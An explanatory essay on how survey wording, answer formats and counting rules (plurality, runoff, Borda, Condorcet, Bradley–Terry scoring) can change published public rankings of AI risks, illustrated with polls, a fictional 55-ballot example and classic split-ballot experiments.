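# How the Method of Asking Shapes Public Rankings of AI Risks

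## What a ranking of AI risks measures

A ranking of AI risks is a list of harms from artificial intelligence, ordered by how much a group of people cares about them. The harms range from fraud and lost jobs to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Pollsters, expert panels, online consultations and citizens' forums all produce such lists, and anyone deciding which harm to tackle first can cite them as a sign of what people want. Some of the differences between lists are real, since different people fear different things and opinions change. Others come from the elicitation method, which is everything between a person's views and the published ranking: the question, its place in the questionnaire, the harms listed, the answer format and the rule for combining answers.

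Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents (programs that act on their own) doing the harm. More people chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). The press release used the 73% figure in its headline, while a computer scientist at the university stressed in the same release that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI.

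Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least 25% of the sample were concerned about human survival and also chose human misuse as the greater worry. People can sincerely give both answers, because they can be very concerned about a harm without it being their greatest concern. The survival question also did not specify who would be behind the threat, and an AI system might endanger humanity because a government or a terrorist group is directing it.

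### Four meanings of priority

"Concern" and "priority" are both ambiguous. A person who ranks a harm first may mean that it troubles her most, that it is the most likely to happen, that it would be the worst if it happened, or that the government or AI companies should deal with it before anything else. Researchers have long distinguished some of these meanings. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* describes how early models treated perceived risk as a combination of severity and likelihood, and how later models distinguished both from feelings such as fear.

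Dana, an invented respondent, is 58 and keeps the books for a building firm. She ranks four harms differently for each meaning (1 is highest).

| Harm | Personal worry | Likelihood | Severity | Government should act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes her job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI-assisted attack on the power grid | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AI escapes human control | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

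Losing her job worries Dana most because she doubts she would find another. She thinks fraud is the most likely harm, since a cloned voice has already fooled her neighbour. She thinks a system that nobody can switch off would be the worst, though it is unlikely. She wants the government to start with the power grid because she can do nothing about it herself, whereas she expects to arrange her own retraining. If the question named AI companies instead of the government, she would rank loss of control first, because the companies run the systems. Her four ranks for each harm add up to ten, so a pollster who combined the columns into one index by adding them would find all the harms tied.

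Real voters show the same gap between likelihood and priority. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two top issues. This doesn't show that voters don't care, because they could name only two issues and had to choose them from all national issues. Someone may also believe in a danger but think nothing can be done about it, or may expect it to be decades away. Experts' top concerns also differ from their severity ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

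Two older studies disagree about whether people's desire for action depends more on how probable or how severe they think a risk is. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, found that people's ratings of risk mostly followed probability, so catching a cold could score as high as getting AIDS, or higher, but their demand for risk reduction mostly followed severity. He found the same pattern among home insurance customers. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, put similar questions to 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. In their study, the desire for action was mainly associated with worry, which depended largely on judged probability.

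If Sjöberg's result holds for AI, respondents asked what the government should do first will give priority to preventing catastrophes, whereas if the result of Baron and colleagues holds, they will give priority to preventing harms they expect to encounter, such as fraud. In either case, asking only how risky something is does not show what respondents want done about it.

### From a person's views to a published ranking

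A polling firm's choice of whom to ask can by itself change a ranking of AI risks. Quinnipiac surveyed adults in general, and The Argument surveyed only registered voters. An open online consultation takes responses from anyone who chooses to take part.

The wording of the firm's question then affects which column of her table Dana uses. "How likely" directs her to one column and "how serious" to another. "How concerned are you" leaves her to pick a column, and readers of the results won't know which one she picked. The order of the questions can also influence her choice. If the interviewer has just spent five minutes asking about her work, she will be thinking about her job when the question about AI comes.

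An open question lets Dana answer in her own words, and coders later sort the answers into categories. The results therefore depend partly on the coders' judgment. If she replies "computers taking over", a coder has to decide whether she means computers taking people's jobs or taking control of humanity. With a closed question, she chooses from the option set, the list of answers that the firm wrote in advance. If the option set has no entry for the power grid, her first choice for government action cannot appear in the results, however many people share it.

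When the answer format is a rating, respondents score each harm separately on a scale, so any number of harms can tie at the top. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a near tie in an AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. Those figures don't show which the public would give up if it had to. Ratings also allow people to report opposite expectations. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones.

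A forced choice requires Dana to prefer one harm to another, or to pick a fixed number of harms from a list. This breaks ties but hides how strongly she feels about the harms she didn't pick. The 33% who chose autonomous agents in the Quinnipiac poll worry more about them than about human misuse, but some other respondents worry about them too.

Finally, the firm needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns individual answers into one collective ranking. Even a single percentage involves such a rule. Quinnipiac's 73% adds the 38% who were "very concerned" to the 35% who were "somewhat concerned". Counting only the "very concerned" in the same interviews would have given 38%.

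In the method note to a poll on AI, Fox News gives a margin of sampling error of three percentage points and adds that "question wording and order can influence results". It gives no figure for that influence, which for a ranking may well be larger than the sampling error.

### What lies behind an answer

Public opinion researchers have long disagreed about whether real respondents have anything like the four tidy columns in Dana's head. Three positions in this dispute lead to quite different readings of a list of AI harms.

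The political scientist Philip Converse took the pessimistic view that many survey answers don't express real opinions. He used a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their latest answer predicted the next one no better than an older answer did, which suggests that they weren't simply changing their minds. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which one group held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. Converse estimated that the group with fixed opinions made up less than a fifth of the electorate. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he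 called the unstable answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

People who had shown an interest in a topic unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions. Converse used this to answer the obvious objection that the questions were bad.

If he is right about AI, a ranking mixes opinions with noise. Suppose 40% of a sample have a settled view on whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger, and 70% of them say misuse. If the other 60% choose at random, splitting evenly, misuse gets 28 + 30 = 58%. The order is still right, but the margin is smaller than among people with a settled view. Now suppose instead that 70% of those without a view choose whichever option they heard last, and that this was loss of control. Misuse then gets 28 + 18 = 46% and ranks second. "The method decides the answer" would be literally true of the 60% without a view, because they have no opinion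 for the method to distort. The remedy would be to let people say that they have no view, and to report separately on those who had thought about the matter beforehand.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff offered a different account, in which people have real values but not a ready-made answer to every question. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) argues that people must build specific preferences from more basic values, and that they look for cues as they do so. The question itself supplies some of the cues. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), the three wrote that "the method becomes the message" when people do not know what they want.

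Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments in which two logically equivalent ways of asking produced opposite rankings. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players saw one bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win. They chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name a selling price for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Because prices are in money, setting them seems to draw players' attention to the amount at stake, while players give more weight to the odds when choosing.

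Another experiment, closer to public policy, compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When respondents chose directly between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive, a task called matching. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have preferred the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues proposed that choosing pushes people towards the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, whereas matching makes them trade one attribute against another. In a further study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher money value on the computer.

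The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals with an experiment designed around thirteen possible objections, but still found them. The reversals disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and someone answering a single poll about AI gets none of those. Applying the findings on bets and road programmes to AI harms is still an inference, because the experiments mostly compared two options with numbers attached, while a list of AI harms usually has more than two items and no numbers.

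On this account, no ranking exists independently of how people are asked, so a better survey could not uncover one. Different methods can produce different but sincere rankings. That does not make every result arbitrary, because people's basic values limit the rankings they can construct. *Conditional Values* (2026) offers some support for the idea that opinions on AI rest on such values, describing the opinions as "value-embedded and contextually differentiated". Since the method partly determines the answer, survey designers have to defend how they asked as well as what they found. Slovic quotes a comparison he had made with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, which likens designers of surveys on environmental values to architects rather than archaeologists.

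Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, were optimistic about the public as a whole, though they accepted that individual answers are shaky. They counted a shift of at least six percentage points as significant. By that measure, answers to 58% of the 1,128 questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical form showed no significant change. Among 173 questions asked often enough to check, answers to only 18% moved back and forth within a short time. Page and Shapiro favoured the explanation that individual errors and passing changes of mind point in all directions and cancel out in a large sample.

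Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, said in the summer that "nothing is stable or stagnant" in public opinion on AI. That seems right for the year before March, but less so for the six months after it.

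Averaging cancels out individual noise but not errors that all respondents share, which is a serious limit for rankings. Each recorded rating of a harm can be treated as the sum of the person's view, a shift caused by the method, and individual noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, averaging over 1,000 independent respondents cuts it to 2/√1000, or about 0.06 points. The shift does not shrink, because everyone heard the same question. If the method raises the ratings of all harms equally, their order stays the same. But if a vivid phrase raises one harm's rating by half a point and does not affect the next harm's, the two can change places, and a larger sample will only make the wrong order look more certain.

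If Page and Shapiro are right, "the method decides the answer" means that the method adds a constant bias to an opinion that does exist, so repeating one question unchanged will still reveal a trend. Comparing the levels of two different questions, such as Quinnipiac's 73% and 33%, is much riskier. Page and Shapiro's surveys had often asked only whether people favoured or opposed a policy, and they acknowledged in a footnote that such data could show little or nothing about whether any one package of policies would beat all the others in a vote.

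## How the counting rule can change the winner

Even if everyone had settled views on AI and a pollster recorded them without error, the published ranking would still depend on the rule used to combine the answers. Several reasonable rules exist, and they can produce different rankings from the same answers. Mathematicians have compared these rules since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections, in a field now called social choice theory. The same arithmetic applies when people rank AI risks instead of candidates.

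### One set of answers, five winners

Suppose 55 people rank five harms from most to least worrying: job loss (A), deepfakes (B), loss of privacy (C), loss of control over AI systems (D) and loss of human skills (E). Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio. The people and their worries are fictional, but the pattern of their ballots comes from Malkevitch (2022), in *Making Voting Equitable*, where A to E are candidates in an election.

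| People | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Job loss (A) | Control (D) | Skills (E) | Privacy (C) | Deepfakes (B) |
| 12 | Deepfakes (B) | Skills (E) | Control (D) | Privacy (C) | Job loss (A) |
| 10 | Privacy (C) | Deepfakes (B) | Skills (E) | Control (D) | Job loss (A) |
| 9 | Control (D) | Privacy (C) | Skills (E) | Deepfakes (B) | Job loss (A) |
| 4 | Skills (E) | Deepfakes (B) | Control (D) | Privacy (C) | Job loss (A) |
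| 2 | Skills (E) | Privacy (C) | Control (D) | Deepfakes (B) | Job loss (A) |

A poll that asks people for their greatest worry and reports the percentages uses the plurality rule, which counts only first choices. Job loss wins with 18 first choices, ahead of deepfakes (12), privacy (10), loss of control (9) and loss of skills (6). The other 37 people all put job loss last, but their last choices don't affect a plurality count.

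A top-two runoff keeps the two harms with the most first choices and counts how many people prefer each to the other. Deepfakes beat job loss 37 to 18.

Successive elimination, also known as instant-runoff voting, removes only the harm with the fewest first choices. That harm's supporters then count towards their next choice, and the process repeats until one harm has a majority. Loss of skills is eliminated first, which raises deepfakes to 16 and privacy to 12. Loss of control now has the fewest, and its nine supporters move to privacy, which rises to 21. Deepfakes are eliminated next, and all 16 of their supporters prefer privacy to job loss, so privacy wins by 37 to 18.

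Under the Borda count, a harm earns one point for every harm ranked below it on a ballot. With five harms, a first place is worth four points and a last place is worth none. Loss of control wins with (18 × 3) + (12 × 2) + (10 × 1) + (9 × 4) + (4 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 136 points, followed by loss of skills with 134, privacy with 107, deepfakes with 101 and job loss with 72.

Borda's contemporary Condorcet proposed that the winner should be the option that beats every other option head to head. Loss of skills beats job loss by 37 to 18, privacy by 36 to 19, deepfakes by 33 to 22 and loss of control by 28 to 27. Loss of skills is therefore the Condorcet winner, although only six people ranked it first.

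The remaining head-to-head results put loss of control second, privacy third, deepfakes fourth and job loss last, the exact reverse of the plurality order. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, summarise the theoretical literature as holding that one method's best choice can easily be another's worst, as happens here with job loss.

Many polls ask people to name their top two or top three concerns and then count mentions. If the 55 people name two harms each, loss of control leads with 27 mentions, one more than deepfakes, while loss of skills ties for last place with 18. If they name three, all 55 mention loss of skills and 45 mention loss of control. Changing "two" to "three" moves loss of skills from the bottom of the list to the top. Fishburn (1974) described this possibility in general terms in *Paradoxes of voting*, though his computer simulations suggested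 that the most extreme paradoxes of this kind are very unlikely in practice.

Each rule has a sensible defence. Plurality picks the harm that the largest group ranks first, and counting top-three mentions picks one that few people dismiss. Choosing the harm that wins under the most rules would not settle the matter, because the result would depend on the choice of rules. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* works through the same ballots and adds a method by the psychologist Clyde Coombs. This method, which repeatedly removes the option with the most last places, also puts loss of skills first.

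### How the list of harms affects the count

A pollster can also change the winner by splitting or merging options. Suppose the firm replaces "job loss" with two items, one about office workers and one about manual workers, and the 18 people who chose job loss divide evenly between them. Deepfakes now lead with 12 first choices, and the two job items tie for third with nine each, although nobody has become less worried about work. Vote splitting like this penalises any concern that the list divides into several items. Merging items has the opposite effect. A single item covering both deepfakes and privacy would collect 22 first choices and beat an undivided job-loss item.

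Splitting job loss into two items also changes the runoff result. The top two are now deepfakes and privacy, and privacy wins by 39 to 16. Privacy still wins under successive elimination, as long as people rank the two job items next to each other, because when one is eliminated, its supporters move to the other.

The Borda count has a different weakness, which is that adding or removing another item can change the winner even if no one changes their mind about the two leading harms. Suppose the firm adds a second item on deepfakes, about cloned voices, and everyone ranks it directly below the first. Loss of skills gains a point from each of the 33 people who rank it above deepfakes, while loss of control gains only 29. The totals become 167 and 165, so loss of skills takes the lead. Leaving privacy off the original list also puts loss of skills ahead, because loss of control falls by 43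 points to 93 and loss of skills falls by 36 to 98.

A rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents such swaps, because the collective order of two options then depends only on how each person orders those two. Plurality and the Borda count both violate this condition. Head-to-head majorities satisfy it, because each comparison leaves out all the other harms, but they can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when every person has one. Suppose a third of people rank job loss first, then deepfakes, then privacy; another third rank deepfakes, then privacy, then job loss; and the rest rank privacy, then job loss, then deepfakes. Two thirds then prefer job loss to deepfakes, two thirds prefer deepfakes to privacy, and two thirds prefer privacy to job loss. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet paradox.

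People have long disputed whether irrelevant alternatives really are irrelevant. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), illustrates the dispute with 100 voters and three options. A majority of 51 rank A first and B second, 35 rank C first and B second, and 14 rank B first and C second. A beats both rivals head to head, but 49 voters put it last. B wins under the Borda count, with 114 points to A's 102.

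Under Condorcet's rule, A's majority decides the winner. Borda's supporters can reply that the position of the other options partly reflects strength of feeling, since a person who places three harms between loss of control and job loss probably sees a bigger difference between those two than a person who places them side by side. That is a reasonable guess if the list covers the subject evenly, but a poor one if the pollster happened to write three items about deepfakes. Someone compiling a list of AI harms has no ready-made set of options to start from.

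### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could avoid all such problems. His theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. It assumes at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** for every possible combination of individual rankings, the rule produces a collective ranking that is complete and transitive. Transitive means that if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z.
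- **Pareto condition:** if everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else thinks.

Head-to-head majority voting fails the first condition because of cycles. Plurality, the runoff, successive elimination and the Borda count fail the third.

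The theorem doesn't imply that a rule goes wrong on every set of ballots or that all rules are equally bad, and it doesn't show how often rules disagree. It applies only when there are at least three options. For two options, Malkevitch cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never harms an option for gaining support. A question limited to two options, such as Quinnipiac's about whether humans or AI agents are the greater worry, therefore raises no dispute about counting.

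The theorem also doesn't cover ratings, because it concerns rules that use only rankings. If people score each harm from 0 to 10, a pollster can order the harms by average score. The result is always transitive, and no one is a dictator. If everyone scores one harm higher than another, its average is higher too. The order of two harms depends only on their own scores, so adding a third harm doesn't change it.

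That last point holds only if respondents rate each risk independently of the others. Someone who gives 10 to the worst item on the list and rates the rest against it will lower her other scores when a more frightening item is added. Averaging also requires one person's 8 to mean roughly the same as another's. Mackie traces Arrow's theorem to a doctrine in economics that such comparisons between people are meaningless. Anyone who publishes average ratings rejects that doctrine, usually without saying so.

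### What averaging assumes

Imagine ten people who score two harms from 0 to 10. Six of them give loss of control a 6 and job loss a 5. The other four give job loss a 10 and loss of control a 1. Job loss has the higher average, 7 against 4, even though six of the ten people scored loss of control higher. Loss of control has the higher median, 6 against 5.

Averaging treats each step on the scale as equal, so the gap between 1 and 10 counts for nine times the gap between 5 and 6. This is right if the four people feel nine times as strongly about the difference, and the average then preserves information about strength of feeling that a forced choice would have lost. But some people just like extreme numbers, and averaging gives them extra influence because of how they answer.

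Researchers can remove differences in how people use the scale by rescaling each person's answers so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Loss of control then averages 0.6 and job loss 0.4, which reverses their order. However, rescaling also removes real differences in intensity, and researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of difference they removed.

Reporting the share of people who score a risk at or above a threshold avoids the assumption of equal steps, but the pollster has to choose the threshold. In the example, job loss leads by 40% to 0% with a threshold of 8, but loss of control leads by 60% to 40% with a threshold of 6.

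Researchers sometimes group individual AI harms into categories and then have to decide how to score each category. Suppose "economic harms" contains job loss with an average score of 8, inequality with 6 and market concentration with 4, while "loss of control" contains one item that scores 7. Averaging the items in each category gives economic harms a 6 and puts loss of control first. Ranking the categories by their highest-scoring item puts economic harms first. Dropping market concentration from the questionnaire would raise the economic average to 7 and produce a tie, so a category can fall in the ranking just because the questionnaire included more of its minor harms.

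### How much do the rules disagree in practice?

*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) recounts the sweeping conclusion that the political scientist William Riker drew from examples like the 55 ballots. In his 1982 book *Liberalism against Populism*, Riker argued that every voting method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, and that different methods can produce different outcomes from the same judgments. He concluded that the collective choice is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people want, and that usually nobody can tell when. He added that people who control the procedure can exploit this. In a survey on AI, whoever writes the list of risks and chooses the counting rule has that power.

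In one of his real examples, which resembles an expert panel on AI risks more than an election, scientists ranked possible trajectories for spacecraft. When analysts applied four voting procedures to the rankings, one set of trajectories won under two of them and another set won under the other two. A third would have won under plurality. The order of the rest also depended on the procedure.

Kurrild-Klitgaard describes a more recent case, the Romanian presidential election of 2009, in which Traian Basescu narrowly beat Mircea Geoana in a runoff. The analyst Warren Smith used polls that matched the candidates in pairs to conclude that majorities very probably preferred Crin Antonescu to Basescu, Basescu to Geoana, and Geoana to Antonescu. Whichever of the three had won, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

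Riker thought that cycles were almost everywhere but went unnoticed. He relied on calculations that treated every possible ranking as equally likely. Under that assumption, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of options grows. Later researchers allowed for indifference between options and for groups of voters with similar views, and found that cycles could then be fairly rare. Real opinions on AI are also unlikely to resemble random rankings, since someone who worries about deepfakes may well worry about privacy for related reasons.

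Mackie objects in *Is Democracy Impossible?* that Riker's examples establish only a logical possibility, and that real-world distributions of preferences behave differently. He argues in *Democracy Defended* that the Condorcet and Borda winners are usually the same in practice.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the claim on four American Psychological Association elections in *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007). These ballots are unusually useful because many people ranked five candidates, probably sincerely. The researchers counted them by the Condorcet, Borda and plurality rules and found strong statistical support for "an unexpected degree of empirical consensus" among the rules. In the association's 2007 presidential election, however, the Borda count would have elected someone other than James Bray, who won on first choices, by successive elimination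 and head to head.

Levin and Nalebuff (1995) compared about a dozen rules on 30 British union elections. Most of the rules produced the same top choice. The exceptions were plurality and the single transferable vote, a relative of successive elimination. The results varied more for lower places, which matters for AI risks because people read the whole list, and an official who can fund work on three harms needs to know which comes third.

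In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often a Condorcet winner existed in four of the much larger ballot collections now available.

| Ballots | Number of contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 73.62% |

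The first three rows support Mackie, because Riker's hidden cycles hardly ever turn up in public elections. But more than a quarter of the website's polls had no Condorcet winner, though some of these may have had ties, which are common in small groups, instead of cycles. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. A workshop in which 30 specialists rank a dozen AI harms is closer in size to these polls than to an election with 70,000 voters.

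The official rule doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every rival head to head. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first choices and Bob Kiss won by successive elimination, but Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, but he had the fewest first choices of the three candidates and was eliminated first. Loss of skills has the same kind of support among the 55 people, with few first choices but broad support among lower choices.

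Even a real cycle can be too slight for a survey to detect. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted, so two of the three margins were below 1%. Sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people could easily have hidden this cycle or created a false one.

How much agreement researchers find also depends on which rules they compare. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections and reports that successive elimination and Condorcet methods produce the same winner the overwhelming majority of the time. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) cites a comparison in which plurality and a version of the Borda count produced the same winner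 only about 76% of the time. Plurality was also one of the two exceptions in the British union elections. This is a problem for polls on AI, because "which of these worries you most?" is a plurality question.

Mackie's account of plurality elections gives another reason to expect more disagreement about harms than about candidates. He points out that these elections tend to discourage all but two serious candidates, because likely losers stay out and voters avoid wasting their votes. He adds that options that cannot respond strategically lack this protection. This applies to AI harms, since a harm cannot drop out of a questionnaire and respondents have little reason to abandon a worry because it is unlikely to come first.

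When one option has broad support, most counting rules will rank it first, so on balance Riker was wrong to suggest that collective rankings are generally arbitrary. His warning that nobody can tell when the method decided the result still applies to the many polls that record only each person's greatest worry, because no one can later recount those answers by another rule. Full rankings allow that check, so the uncertainty Riker described comes partly from collecting too little information.

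The ballots can also help choose the rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes splitting the ballots into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both, and preferring the rule whose two rankings differ least. In the paper's test on 25 American municipal elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both groups in 21 elections, but it was not always the same rule. Successive elimination, which the cities used, was sometimes the least consistent. The elections in which no rule did well had many candidates, which suggests that long lists of harms will also give unstable rankings. Consistency is not enough to make a rule good, because a rule that ignored the ballots and listed the harms alphabetically would pass the test perfectly.

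### Lessons from collecting human judgements for AI

AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models on people's judgements. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who should give feedback, what type to collect and how to combine it. A pollster who ranks AI harms has to make the same decisions.

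Developers typically show people two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a model that gives each answer a score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer X to Y is 1/(1 + e^−(x − y)), where x and y are the two scores. These scores can be read as estimates of quality from noisy data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when people disagree, the model also works as a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each option, it orders the options exactly as the Borda count does.

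The result applies to any survey that asks people to choose between pairs of harms and fits this model. Suppose a firm collected such comparisons from the 55 people and showed every pair equally often. Loss of control would win 136 of its 220 possible comparisons, or 61.8%, and loss of skills would win 134, or 60.9%. The firm would publish loss of control as the top concern even though 28 of the 55 people put loss of skills above it. Online consultations in which participants vote on pairs of statements also need a rule for turning wins into scores.

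Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics say it can reward bland options. In a ranking of AI harms, a worry that almost everyone ranks fairly high can beat one that a large minority considers the most urgent and everyone else dismisses. This is why job loss comes last among the 55 people.

Near-duplicates also distort these scores. When a language model generates many versions of one answer, their number can influence the scores of all the answers. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so that adding another near-copy provably makes little difference. In a ranking of harms, it would reduce the effect of listing deepfakes twice. But someone would still have to decide whether voice-cloning fraud is closer to deepfakes or to ordinary theft, and that decision could change the ranking.

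Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. If each person compares only one pair of harms, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half care passionately about one harm and half about the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preference types. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also provide much more information than asking them to choose between two. Researchers could therefore learn more by giving each respondent several comparisons, and recording who made which, than by pooling single answers from more people.

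Even with more information, choosing a counting rule requires a value judgment. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values instead of adding them favours the first option, which has broader appeal. Some online consultations favour broad appeal in another way, by giving a statement a high score only when every opinion group accepts it.

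If majorities form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them, however much data is collected. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the options so that, on average, no other option or lottery beats the result in a majority comparison. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Otherwise, several options share it. A lottery is an odd way to report which risk the public fears most. Some theorists hope that discussion beforehand will make cycles rarer. If a cycle remains, a pollster can give the harms in it the same rank.

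## What survey experiments show about order, options and answer format

The answers that a counting rule tallies depend on how the pollster asked the question. Researchers measure this effect with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference in answers larger than sampling error must come from the question. The classic experiments were run long before pollsters asked about AI, and they covered jobs, children, abortion and crime.

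Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that this design shows whether two versions give the same result, but usually not which version is better, because nobody can look up a person's true opinion.

The order of options can change even answers about facts. In a telephone experiment from their review, interviewers asked whether a family's income was above each of a series of figures. When they started at $5,000 and worked up until the respondent said no, 37.5% of respondents reported $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and worked down until the respondent said yes, 63.7% did. Respondents probably wanted to finish the question quickly, which they could do by saying no early in the first version, giving a low income, or yes early in the second, giving a high one.

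### What the list leaves out

Some of the largest effects come from which options a question offers. In an experiment that Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987, one group of Americans named the most important problem facing the country in their own words. Fewer than 3% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group heard a list of those four problems but could name a different one. In that group, 60% chose one of the four, and 32% chose the quality of public schools, compared with about 1% in the first group.

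Schuman and Scott had deliberately listed problems that people rarely named, but Schuman and Stanley Presser had earlier tested a list that looked quite reasonable. They asked people what they most wanted in a job and gave some of them a card showing five features. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.1% of people with the card chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave answers that coders put under "stimulating work", the closest match to accomplishment, and 1.8% mentioned promotion. High income got almost the same share both ways, about 12%, so advancement beat income on the card but came far behind it in the open answers.

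Nearly 60% of the open answers fit none of the five features. Many people mentioned pleasant work, good conditions or liking the job. Yet only 1% of the people who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

This is why adding "other, please specify" does not fix an incomplete list. Respondents who use it must reject every listed option and think of a better one, which is harder than recognising an acceptable one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, apply the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" to respondents who settle for a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one. The list also suggests to respondents what sort of answer the interviewer wants. A pollster who sees that only 1% chose "other" may conclude that the list was complete, even though the list itself kept that number low.

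Schuman and Presser wondered whether their list was just poor, so they drew up a new one from the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new categories covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed questions still gave different results. The format also changed comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they used their own words.

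### What open questions miss

Open questions avoid the problem of a poorly chosen list of answers, but they record what comes to mind at the time, which the news affects. Gallup found that mentions of energy as the country's most important problem rose very substantially from 3% in a single month. Health care had risen quickly on Gallup's list in 1993–94, when the Clinton administration was trying to reform it, and fell again once it left the news.

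Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain such swings in a way that resembles Slovic's account of constructed preferences. They argue that most people hold a mix of only partly consistent ideas, so an answer depends on which of them the question and recent events bring to mind.

The wording of an open question can steer people almost as strongly as a list of answer options. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of the question about the most important problem. The table shows the percentage who mentioned each problem first.

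| Question (shortened) | Economy or unemployment | Environment or global warming | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49 | 1 | 2 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32 | 7 | 6 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10 | 25 | 10 |

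The difference between the first and last versions also appeared in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults, where the economy fell from 54% to 16% and the environment rose from 2% to 21%. In a third experiment, conducted online, changing "important" to "serious" made little difference by itself. The economy went from 51% to 46% and the environment stayed at 1%.

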